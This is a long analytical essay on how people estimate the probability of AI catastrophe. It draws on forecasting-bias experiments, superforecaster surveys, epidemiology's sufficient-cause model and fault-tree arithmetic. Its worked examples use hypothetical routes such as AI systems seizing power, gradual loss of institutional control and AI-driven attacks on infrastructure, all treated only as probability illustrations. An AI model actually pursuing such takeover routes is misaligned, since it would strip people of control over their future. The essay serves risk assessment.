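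### Judging a whole sequence at once

People often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen when they judge it without multiplying. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their judgments of the series stayed too close to the probability of its individual events, so they overrated gambles in which every event had to happen and underrated gambles in which at least one had to happen.

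For example, if 90% of the marbles in a bag are red, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, is 48%. Someone whose estimate stays near 90% will prefer this bet to a fair coin toss, though it is slightly worse. If only 10% of the marbles are red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven draws is 52%, but this bet looks poor to anyone whose estimate stays near 10%.

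People can judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, though this can't be true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They told 142 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, and 85% judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller". Practising physicians did no better when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% of them ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

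The experiment closest to AI forecasting tested 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean (an average suited to very small numbers) was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended in the same year. Their mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Students made a similar mistake when they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

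Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first judgment raises the second. They warn forecasters that adding plausible causes to a detailed scenario can make it seem more probable, although each addition can only lower its probability. Experience with the separate events may not help much. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that such experience made people's joint estimates track the true values more closely but did not reduce the overestimation.

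An estimator who multiplies probabilities can't commit the conjunction fallacy, because adding a step can never raise the total. The experiments are more relevant to the gut feeling that people compare with the total. When someone multiplies their probabilities, gets 5% and feels that this is far too low, the feeling may come from having a vivid story in mind. The feeling may still be more accurate than the total in a particular case, but these experiments give no reason to expect that.

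Tversky and Kahneman also give a reason to worry that step-by-step estimates are too high. They report that earlier work had shown that a strong causal link distorts judgments of conditional probability as well. If an estimator can easily picture how unsafe deployment leads to takeover, they may overestimate the probability of takeover given unsafe deployment, and multiplying the steps won't correct that.

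Outcomes that can happen in many ways are an exception. Tversky and Kahneman note that thinking in scenarios makes a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. People may therefore judge AI catastrophe too probable if they picture it as a sequence of events, but too improbable if they picture it as the failure of a careful safety plan.

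### How the list changes the answer

The way an estimator divides up a question can change the answer even if the facts stay the same. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people give probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability that a hypothesis H is true, and not its alternative A, is

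s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that the person sees for it. Splitting a description into specific possibilities brings more evidence to mind and so tends to raise its support. The experiments confirmed that unpacking a hypothesis in this way raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's support is 10 for "AI catastrophe" and 90 for "no AI catastrophe". They would judge the probability of catastrophe to be 10/100, or 10%. If a list of ways catastrophe could happen raises its support to 15, the judged probability rises to 15/105, or about 14%. If a list of ways to avoid catastrophe instead raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 120, the judged probability falls to 10/130, or about 8%.

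Support theory is about how people judge alternatives, whereas the stages in a chain must all happen for there to be a catastrophe. But each stage is also a point where catastrophe might be avoided, and these ways of avoiding it are alternatives. A reader may therefore treat Carlsmith's six premises as six separate reasons for hope. If so, support theory predicts that the reader will give a lower estimate than they would if asked about catastrophe as a single question. This doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because the reader may overlook real safeguards when answering the single question.

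The theory also implies that the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its only alternative add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Asking how likely people are to stop an AI takeover could therefore give a higher or lower estimate of the risk than asking how likely they are to fail.

Another set of experiments, reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, first published in 1978), tested what happens when a list is incomplete. One group saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with six branches for causes such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw the diagram with three of the six branches missing, and should have moved the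 share of those branches to "all other problems".

| Group that saw the shortened diagram | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| Students, without the starting system, ignition and mischief (29 people) | 14% | 47% |
| Students, without the battery, fuel system and engine (26 people) | 23% | 61% |
| Car mechanics, without the same branches as the first group (16 people) | 22% | 44% |

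The right-hand column comes from students and mechanics who saw the full diagram. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience and still missed about half of what had been left out. Slovic and colleagues report that in a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures less likely overall. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested several explanations and found that people underweight unlisted causes because those causes don't come easily to mind.

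This is the clearest experimental reason to expect chain estimates to be too low. A car fails to start if any one branch fails, and a catastrophe may also have several routes. A chain covers one of them, and the others get only a remark at the end. Carlsmith's guess that cases outside his premises would add a percentage point or two is an estimate of "all other problems", which the students and mechanics got wrong. He may still be right, but this estimate deserves less trust than the other estimates.

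Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two branches. If this carries over to AI forecasts, an estimator who splits "people stop the AI in time" into detection and shutdown may give survival more weight just because of the split. The same effect can raise an estimate of doom if the estimator splits one danger into several and leaves the safeguards as one item.

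### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a company that employs "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), had a group of them estimate probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. They first made their estimates separately, then discussed them on a shared platform, and last updated them in May 2023. Their median probabilities were 80% for the systems becoming feasible, 90% for strong incentives, 58% for safe systems being much harder to build, 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for permanent disempowerment and 40% for that being an existential catastrophe.

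These multiply to about 0.2%. But the forecasters also estimated the probability that all six premises were true, and the median was 1%, five times as high. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, since the same people's estimates for the separate premises implied a much lower probability than their direct estimate.

The gap doesn't prove that, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. This can happen with just three forecasters and two steps, even if each forecaster multiplies correctly.

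| Forecaster | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Carla | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The product of the two medians is 4%, but the median of the forecasters' own products is 18%. All three forecasters are consistent, but Ann and Ben disagree about which step is the obstacle, and taking the median of each column discards that disagreement. With other numbers, the product of the medians can be the higher figure. If the three had given 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%, the medians would multiply to 25%, while the median of their products would be 9%.

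Checking for bias would require comparing each forecaster's overall estimate with the product of that forecaster's step probabilities. In its survey, Good Judgment described the worry that forecasters might fail to condition properly on earlier steps or might avoid extreme numbers. It then asked them whether the product differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's summary of the results includes the question but no tally of the answers.

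Even if direct estimates differed from the product of the steps consistently in one direction, that would not show which number was wrong. A forecaster who dislikes going below 1% could write 1% for the overall risk when their careful steps imply 0.2%. Here the preference for middling numbers distorts only the direct estimate. But the same preference could also inflate the product. If a forecaster thought disempowerment had a 1% chance but wrote 5%, the product would be five times too high.

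The survey contains a clearer sign that wording matters. The forecasters gave an 80% chance of the powerful planning systems Carlsmith describes by 2070. Asked separately about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, they gave a 40% chance by the same date. Carlsmith says the two estimates can be compatible because the definitions differ, but he doubts they differ enough to explain such a large gap.

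Carlsmith and the superforecasters used the same six steps, so the number of steps doesn't explain their disagreement. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about the first three steps, whose probabilities multiply to 42% with their medians and 21% with his numbers. They were far more optimistic about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% with their medians and 25% with his numbers. If the superforecasters are wrong, they are probably wrong about whether AI systems will do serious damage and whether people will regain control, and correcting for the number of steps wouldn't settle those questions.

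Carlsmith's three-premise version, which also came to about 5%, would be a weak test of whether the number of steps affects the answer, even if he had written it with no memory of the longer version. If caution made each of his numbers 11% too low, as in the example with 85% and 95%, three steps would give roughly 7% where six gave 5%. His estimate varied by more than that with his mood. A better test would randomly assign many forecasters to versions of the same argument with three, six or twelve steps, much as Fischhoff and colleagues gave different diagrams to different groups.

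### Ten steps to transformative AGI

A long chain of steps can also give a very low probability to something that is only one premise in someone else's chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an Open Philanthropy contest seeking arguments about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. They defined transformative AGI, roughly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which excluded superhuman AI that is expensive to run. They listed ten necessary steps and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

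| Step (by 2043) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| People find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
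| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Correcting for a mild preference for middling numbers would not make Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2043 estimate high, though its ten steps and 0.4% result make it an obvious target for the charge of multiple-stage fallacy. If every step's probability were too low by the same ratio as 85% is to 95%, correcting them all would raise the result only to 1.2%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also gave a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. If the same ten steps apply, their probabilities for that date must average about 91%. They were apparently willing to give high probabilities when there was enough time, so the deadline lowers the 2043 estimate more than the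 number of steps does.

A more damaging objection came from a commenter on the EA Forum, where the work appeared as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. The commenter asked what the 60% for algorithms meant. The argument for it drew on the many ways complicated projects go wrong in practice, so it looked like a judgment of whether AGI was feasible all things considered. Yet later steps lowered the total again because the algorithms might be too slow to be useful. If the 60% already allows for slow algorithms, the estimate counts the same obstacle twice. This is a different error from choosing timid numbers, and stating that every step is conditional doesn't prevent it. To avoid it, the estimator has to say exactly what remains uncertain after each step.

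Some critics would also say that early AGI would speed up the later steps, for instance by helping to build chip factories. One reply in the same discussion was that an AGI can't help build the computers needed to train it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried instead to condition on what might come before such an AGI, such as better specialised AI or human-level AGI that is too expensive for general use. That is the right way to condition if the chips have to come first. But if expensive AGI arrives well before 2043, it has years to help make cheaper AGI possible.

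AI has improved so much since 2023, especially in software and mathematics, that 60% now looks low for the algorithms step, although no system yet does nearly all valuable work at human cost. Treating the first two steps as already achieved would raise the total only from 0.4% to 1.7%, if the later numbers stayed the same. Treating the cost step as achieved too would raise it to about 10%.

The later numbers shouldn't stay the same, however, because each is an average over all the worlds where the earlier steps happen by 2043, including those where the algorithms arrive in 2042 and leave no time for anything else. Suppose the algorithms are equally likely to come early or late, and the 16% for low running costs is the average of 30% if they come early and 2% if they come late. Once they have come early, the right number is 30%, and the total rises from 1.7% to about 3.1%, even with the steps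 for robots, chips and power unchanged.

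## Sufficient causes and shared components in epidemiology

Even a chain with the right conditional probabilities covers only one way for an outcome to happen. Epidemiologists usually have to consider several. *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, traces the field's first definition of a cause to 1957. Under that definition, a single factor caused a disease if reducing people's exposure to it reduced the disease. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed a more general model, in which causes act in combinations and one disease can have many such combinations. Diagrams of the model show each combination as a pie and each cause as a slice, so epidemiologists also call it the causal pie model.

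### Rothman's model

In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) introduce the model with a light switch. Turning on the switch seems to make the light shine, but it works only if there is power, sound wiring and a working bulb. People think of the switch as the cause because everything else is usually in place before it is turned on.

A sufficient cause is a set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease and contains nothing superfluous. Each member of the set is a component cause. Smoking is a component cause of lung cancer, but it isn't sufficient. Some people smoke without getting the disease, apparently because of their genes or earlier experiences. A component that belongs to every sufficient cause is necessary. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the tuberculosis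 bacterium. Nobody can have tuberculosis without it, but many carriers never develop the active disease.

Most known causes of disease are neither necessary nor sufficient. Removing one can still prevent many cases, even if nobody knows the other components, because every sufficient set that includes it becomes incomplete.

Rothman and Greenland's main example is a broken hip. A head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later they fall on an icy path and break a hip. Their shoes, their weight, a strong wind and the lack of a handrail may also have contributed. In this model the head injury and the ice interact, although they are years apart, because both belong to the set of causes that together broke the hip. The person would not have fallen that day if either had been absent.

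The injury did not affect how icy the path was. The injury and the ice can still interact even if they are statistically independent, as a gas leak and a spark can.

### Mackie's short circuit

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described the same structure a decade before Rothman. *Causes and Conditions* (1965) gives the example of a house fire that experts conclude was caused by a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie described the short circuit as an "insufficient but necessary part" of a set of conditions that was itself "unnecessary but sufficient". He called such a cause an INUS condition, after the initials of those four adjectives. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025)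 equates Rothman's component causes with INUS conditions.

Mackie writes the full explanation of a fire as a formula:

(A and B and C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) or …

Here A is the short circuit, B is the flammable material and C is the absence of a sprinkler. The other brackets are other ways for the fire to start. A missing safeguard counts as a component, just as the danger it would have stopped does. Carlsmith's six premises fill one bracket of such a formula for AI catastrophe, and the percentage point or two that he adds for other cases has to cover all the remaining brackets.

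The same component can appear in more than one bracket. In Mackie's cricket example, a team's wicket-keeper, who stands behind the batsman and catches the ball, is also a good batsman. He is injured during a match, so he can't bat in his team's second innings, and his substitute drops a catch that he would have taken. Either setback would have been enough to lose the match, so fixing only one, by finding another good batsman or a better substitute, would not have saved the team. Preventing the injury would have saved it, because the injury is a component of both brackets.

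### Why a cause can look weak

Epidemiologists usually measure the strength of a cause by how much more common a disease becomes when a population is exposed to the cause. Rothman and Greenland note that this depends on the prevalence of the other causes needed to produce the disease. Suppose a disease occurs in everyone who has both A and B, and in no one else. Giving everyone A makes 1% of people ill if 1% have B, and 60% ill if 60% have B. A looks sixty times stronger in the second population, although it works in the same way in both.

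*The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) uses phenylketonuria to show how misleading it can be to judge a cause by how much variation it explains. People with this disease have a genetic mutation that prevents them from properly processing an amino acid in their food. Everyone on Earth eats the amino acid, so genes explain all the variation in who gets the disease. On an imaginary planet where everyone has the mutation but only some people eat the amino acid, diet would explain all the variation, though the mechanism is the same. Doctors on Earth treat the disease through diet, even though diet explains none of the variation here.

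The same mistake is easy to make with a chain estimate. Every catastrophe in Carlsmith's estimate requires strong incentives, so a policy that removed them would prevent all of those catastrophes. A reader might still conclude that incentives hardly matter, because Carlsmith gives them a probability of 80%, which lowers his total much less than the premises at 40% do. But a high probability means that a component will probably be present, which is a reason to worry about it.

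### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Rothman and Greenland illustrate another consequence with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, measured in cases per 100,000 person-years. One person-year is one person followed for one year.

| | No alcohol | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Suppose smoking and alcohol cause all the differences between these groups. People who both smoke and drink have a rate of 12. Without smoking, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. Without alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%.

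The two shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both smoking and alcohol. Preventing either would have prevented those cases, so they count towards both shares. With more components the total can rise further, and Rothman and Greenland say it has no upper limit. Wensink and colleagues write that a light which needs five things to shine contains "500% causality".

In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in an unpublished paper that exposures at work might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% was left for work. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious. The 40% estimate may still have been too high, but the critics could not show that by subtraction, because a cancer caused by smoking and asbestos together counts toward both shares.

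The argument would be just as bad in a debate about AI. Suppose solving alignment would remove 80% of the risk of catastrophe. Better control of misaligned systems might, on its own, also remove 80% if most routes to catastrophe require both misalignment and a failure of control.

### Causal pie weights

To divide up the cases without counting any of them twice, epidemiologists can assign them to whole sets of causes instead of to single components. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, call the resulting shares causal pie weights. With two exposures there are four kinds of set, each of which may also include other, unnamed components. For the people who both smoke and drink, the rates above give these weights:

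| Sets that include | Cases per 100,000 person-years | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither smoking nor alcohol | 1 | 8% |
| Alcohol but not smoking | 3 − 1 = 2 | 17% |
| Smoking but not alcohol | 4 − 1 = 3 | 25% |
| Both | 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6 | 50% |

The weights add up to 100%, and the earlier figures are sums of these weights. Smoking's 75% is the 25% from sets with smoking alone plus the 50% from sets with both. Alcohol's 67% is the 17% from sets with alcohol alone plus the same 50%.

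Lee and Wu apply the method to deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. They attribute 19.7% of the deaths to smoking without betel quid (a stimulant that people chew), 18.5% to betel quid without smoking, 27.1% to the two together and 34.7% to neither. If nobody chewed betel quid, deaths would fall by 45.6%, which is the 18.5% that needed betel quid without smoking plus the 27.1% that needed both.

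They also take five risk factors for oesophageal cancer, whose published shares of deaths worldwide add up to 115.8%. They assign about 42% of the deaths to sets with just one of the five factors, about 33% to sets with several, and 25% to sets with none, a group that simple addition had excluded because the shares already exceeded 100%.

These weights depend on strong assumptions, which Lee and Wu admit are hard to check. One assumption is that neither exposure ever prevents the disease, and another is that nobody completes two kinds of set at the same moment. The second can fail when two sets share a component and that component is the last to occur. The oesophageal figures also require that the five factors occur independently and multiply one another's effects.

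### When more than one set is complete

If someone has all the components of two sufficient causes, removing one of the causes would not prevent the disease. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) calls this redundancy and shows that it becomes more common when sufficient causes share components.

They consider only people who have a particular exposure. One sufficient cause consists of the exposure and component A. Another consists of components B and C and doesn't involve the exposure. If each of the three components is present in 40% of these people, independently of the others, the share who complete both sets is

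0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

Now suppose that the other set consists of A and D instead, with D also present in 40%. Anyone with A and D completes both sets, so the share is

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

In both versions, 40% of the exposed people complete the first set and 16% complete the second. When the sets share a component, more people complete both, so the share who complete at least one falls from 49.6% to 40%.

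Redundancy also increases as components become more common. If B is present in 60% of people instead of 40%, the share who complete both separate sets rises from 6.4% to 9.6%.

Two sets can also overlap without sharing a component, if an earlier cause helps to produce a component of each. This kind of dependence raises the risk when it links components of the same set, but lowers it when it links separate sets. For example, an earthquake that causes both a gas leak and a spark makes an explosion more likely. Suppose instead that it causes a short circuit in one room and knocks over an oil stove in another, and that either would burn the house down. If these accidents tend to happen together, the house is less likely to burn down than if they happened independently with the same individual probabilities.

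In *How many are affected?* (2010), a reply to Gatto and Campbell, the epidemiologist Charles Poole argues that sets of causes with nothing in common are unrealistic in many settings. His simplest example is tonsillitis. Every way of getting it requires tonsils, so anyone susceptible to one way is more likely to be susceptible to another.

Redundancy can also hide a real cause. Gatto and Campbell imagine a 12-year study of liver cancer that includes a woman with a genetic deletion. The deletion and exposure to aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, complete a sufficient cause after four years, and she develops cancer. Without the deletion, hepatitis C and alcohol would have given her cancer after eight years. The deletion brought her cancer forward by four years, but this effect is missed if researchers only count who has cancer after 12 years.

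Forecasts with a deadline also don't measure how long a catastrophe is delayed within that deadline. Suppose a safety measure prevents an AI catastrophe in 2040, but another set of causes produces one in 2060. People have gained twenty years, but the answer to "Will there be a catastrophe by 2070?" is still yes.

Poole objects to one detail of the liver cancer example. A sufficient cause always produces its outcome, so if the woman completed a second set after eight years, she should have developed cancer a second time. But Gatto and Campbell allow each person only one liver cancer. Poole concludes that the second set must have been incomplete.

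This objection matters for AI because an existential catastrophe can happen only once. If AI systems kill everyone in 2040, a second set of causes that would have led to a gradual loss of control by 2060 will never be complete. An estimator therefore has to define the probability of each route. If it is the probability that the route actually brings about the catastrophe, the routes exclude each other and the estimator can add their probabilities, leaving aside the rare case where two finish together. If it is the probability that the route would be completed if nothing else intervened, adding counts some futures twice.

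### From populations to a single event

The logic of sets applies to a one-off event as well as to a disease. A missing component leaves its set incomplete, whether or not anyone has measured its effect. If a component belongs to every set, removing it prevents the outcome. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes the model as more important for concepts than for drawing inferences from data, even within epidemiology, because several mechanisms can often account for the same effect in a given person.

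Steps in a chain fit the model less neatly than short circuits and sprinklers do. A sufficient cause makes its outcome inevitable, but AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without permanently disempowering humanity. Epidemiologists account for the components they can't name by giving each pie a slice labelled U. Carlsmith's 40% for permanent disempowerment can similarly be read as the probability that whatever else disempowerment requires will also be present.

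Rothman and Greenland say that most, and sometimes all, components of a sufficient cause are unknown for biological effects. Researchers can still count how many smokers get lung cancer and compare them with non-smokers, without knowing why other smokers don't get it. Nobody can compare civilisations that built powerful AI under strong incentives with civilisations that built it without them. The 40% in Gatto and Campbell's example is a share of actual people, whereas a 40% in an AI estimate is a degree of belief. Someone who calculated from their own probabilities that misalignment accounts for 75% of the risk would only be restating what they already believed.

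Suzuki notes that nobody can observe which sufficient causes a particular person is at risk of. In Gatto and Campbell's hypothetical study, a group of 100 people loses a total of 20 years free of liver cancer because of the genetic deletion. Poole points out that three, four or five of them could have lost those years, and that no analysis of the study's data could show how many did.

Measures of synergy, meaning a joint effect greater than the sum of the separate effects, depend even more heavily on such data. Rothman's synergy index for two factors is

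S = (R₁₁ − 1) / [(R₁₀ − 1) + (R₀₁ − 1)]

where R₁₁ is the risk with both factors, divided by the risk with neither, and R₁₀ and R₀₁ are the same ratios for each factor alone. If the effects simply add up, S is 1. The head and neck cancer rates give (12 − 1) / (3 + 2) = 2.2, so smoking and alcohol together add more than twice as much as they would if their separate effects were merely added.

In May 2026, La Torre and D'Urso extended the index to three or more factors in *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation*. Their version divides the extra risk from having all the factors by the total extra risk across every partial combination. They tested it with data on macular degeneration, an eye disease of old age. The index was 1.783 for alcohol, smoking and a family history of the disease, which they interpret as synergy. With high cholesterol in place of family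 history, it was 0.756, which they interpret as no more than additive.

The second interpretation looks wrong. Suppose three factors add 1, 2 and 3 to the relative risk and their effects are additive. Together they add 6. The single factors add 6 in total and the three pairs add 3, 4 and 5, so the index is 6/18, or one third. A value of 0.756 for three factors therefore indicates that some effects are more than additive.

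To calculate either value, La Torre and D'Urso had to estimate the odds of disease for eight groups of people, one for each combination of the three factors. Calculating an equivalent index for AI would require the frequency of catastrophe in eight groups of civilisations, defined by whether they had, for instance, misaligned systems, reckless competition and weak oversight.

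## Calculating the risk from several overlapping sets of causes

Nobody has such data for AI, but an estimator can still calculate the risk their beliefs imply when several sets of causes could each bring about a catastrophe. They need a probability for each cause, a list of the sets it belongs to, and some view of how the causes depend on one another.

### Three routes with one shared component

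Suppose an AI catastrophe can happen only if developers deploy capable AI under competitive pressure and with weak oversight. This is component A, and it has a probability of 50%. Once A is present, any one of three developments completes a set of causes: AI systems seize power, a small group of people uses AI systems to seize power, or institutions gradually lose control. Given A, each development has an independent 30% chance of happening if no other catastrophe comes first. These numbers are illustrative.

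A chain estimate for AI systems seizing power gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. To include the other two routes, the estimator needs the probability that at least one set is complete. For any three sets X, Y and Z, it is

P(X or Y or Z) = P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) − P(X and Y) − P(X and Z) − P(Y and Z) + P(X and Y and Z)

This is the inclusion-exclusion formula. As with two events, it subtracts the overlap between each pair once. The first six terms add a future with three complete sets three times and subtract it three times, so the last term adds it back once.

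The probabilities for pairs of sets are easy to get wrong. Two sets are both complete if A and their two developments happen, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 4.5%. Multiplying 15% by 15% gives only 2.25%, because it includes the probability of A twice. With the correct figure for each pair, the total is 45% − 13.5% + 1.35%, or about 32.9%.

It is quicker to condition on the shared component:

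P(catastrophe) = P(A) × [1 − P(none of the three developments happens, given A)] = 0.5 × (1 − 0.7³) = 32.9%

A is present in 1,000 of 2,000 possible futures. None of the three developments happens in 343 of those 1,000, so the other 657 end in catastrophe. If some sets didn't need A, the estimator would do the same calculation for the futures without A and add the two results.

Someone who treats the three sets as independent gets 1 − 0.85³ = 38.6%. This is too high because it treats A as a separate chance event in each set, although developers either deploy AI in these conditions or don't, and the answer is the same for all three. Adding the probabilities of the three sets gives 45%. The single chain misses more than half of the risk, but both shortcuts overstate it, and their error grows as more sets are added.

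| Number of routes, each with a 30% chance given A | Correct total | Sets treated as independent | Sum of the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 38.6% | 45% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 55.6% | 75% |
| 10 | 48.6% | 80.3% | 150% |
| 20 | just under 50% | 96.1% | 300% |

The correct total can't exceed 50%, however many routes the estimator adds, because all of them need A. Someone who lists twenty routes to catastrophe and concludes that it is almost certain may have overlooked that all twenty need A. To defend a figure above 50%, they would have to argue that A is more likely than that or find a route that doesn't need it. One such route might be a government building dangerous AI in secret, without any competitors. If that had a 10% chance, independently of everything else, the total would rise to 39.6% and the limit to 55%.

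### When the routes influence one another

Suppose that AI systems seizing power would raise the chance that institutions lose control from 30% to 60%, and that the chance otherwise stays at 30%. The total risk is still 32.9%, because the futures in which AI systems seize power were already counted as catastrophes.

This is easy to miss because the overall chance that institutions lose control, given A, has risen to 39% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30%). An estimator who puts 39% into the formula as if it were independent gets 35.1%, which counts some catastrophes twice. The influence would raise the total only if it also worked in futures where AI systems didn't seize power. For instance, a failed attempt to seize power might leave institutions too weak to keep control.

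Now suppose the estimator is sure that the overall chance of institutions losing control is 30% given A, but still thinks it is 60% if AI systems seize power. The chance if they don't seize power must then be about 17%. More of the losses of control fall in futures that already count as catastrophes because AI systems seize power, so the total risk of catastrophe drops to 29.7%.

Dependence has the opposite effect on components that need each other. Add a fourth set, in which an AI-driven attack disables essential infrastructure (C1) and the systems for restoring it also fail (C2). Neither is a catastrophe alone. If each has a 40% chance given A, independently, both happen in 16% of the futures with A, and the total rises from 32.9% to

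0.5 × (1 − 0.7³ × 0.84) = 35.6%

If the attack raises the restoration systems' chance of failure to 70%, both happen in 28% of those futures and the total rises to 37.7%. How often the restoration systems fail without an attack doesn't affect this total, because that failure does no harm by itself.

The reason for the two opposite effects is that, for any two events,

P(both) + P(at least one) = P(first event) + P(second event)

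If the individual probabilities of two events stay fixed, raising the chance that both happen lowers the chance that at least one happens by the same amount. For two independent events that each have a 40% probability, the chance that both happen is 16%, and the chance that at least one happens is 64%. If dependence raises the 16% to 28%, the 64% falls to 52%. So if each component's probability stays fixed, positive dependence within a set raises the risk, and positive dependence between sets lowers it.

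One background fact can have both effects. In the earlier example, two worlds are equally likely, and every step has a 90% chance in one and a 30% chance in the other. Suppose that two separate sets of steps could each cause a catastrophe.

| Method | Two sets of two steps | Two sets of five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every step as independent (60% each) | 59.0% | 14.9% |
| Allow for dependence within each set, but treat the sets as independent | 69.8% | 50.5% |
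| Allow for dependence everywhere | 56.8% | 41.9% |

Treating everything as independent gives just over a third of the correct risk when each set has five steps, and slightly more than the correct risk when each has two. Someone who knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and corrects only for dependence within each set will overestimate the risk in both cases. So the fact that causes interact doesn't by itself show that an estimate is too low. Whether it is depends on which causes interact and how many steps each set has.

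### What prevention achieves

If people prevent AI systems from seizing power but change nothing else, the risk from the original three routes falls from 32.9% to 0.5 × (1 − 0.7²) = 25.5%. Preventing A cuts it to zero. In a single chain, preventing either would end the risk, so the chain gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

AI systems would complete their route to catastrophe in 15% of futures, but blocking that route would prevent catastrophe in only about 7% of futures. In the rest of the 15%, another route would be completed anyway, which is the redundancy that Gatto and Campbell describe.

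Removing a second route lowers the risk from 25.5% to 15%, and removing the third lowers it to zero. The three removals reduce the risk by about 7, 11 and 15 percentage points. Someone who evaluated three policies separately, each against one route, would credit each with about 7 points and expect a total reduction of about 22, but together the policies would remove all 33. In the smoking and alcohol example, adding the separate reductions overstated the total, because many of those cancers required both causes.

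### Cut sets and their bounds

Reliability engineers have calculated risks of this kind for decades. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the practice to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, the first to use fault trees on a large scale. A fault tree starts with the accident, called the top event, and works back through AND and OR gates to the basic failures that could produce it. From the tree, engineers derive the minimal cut sets, which an epidemiologist would call sufficient causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of component failures that would cause the whole system to fail.

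The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has software for these calculations. Its technical manual, the NRC's *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8*, notes that an ordinary model can produce millions of minimal cut sets. Inclusion-exclusion has 7 terms for three sets but over a quadrillion for fifty, so the software generally uses it only for fewer than fifty sets. Otherwise engineers approximate. They can add the probabilities of the cut sets, though the sum may come to more than 1, or they can use the software's default:

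1 − (1 − C₁) × (1 − C₂) × … × (1 − Cₘ)

where C₁ to Cₘ are the probabilities of the cut sets. This is the Esary-Proschan bound, named after the two researchers who published it in 1970. It is the same formula that gave 38.6% for the three AI routes. As an estimate it was wrong, but as an upper limit it is correct.

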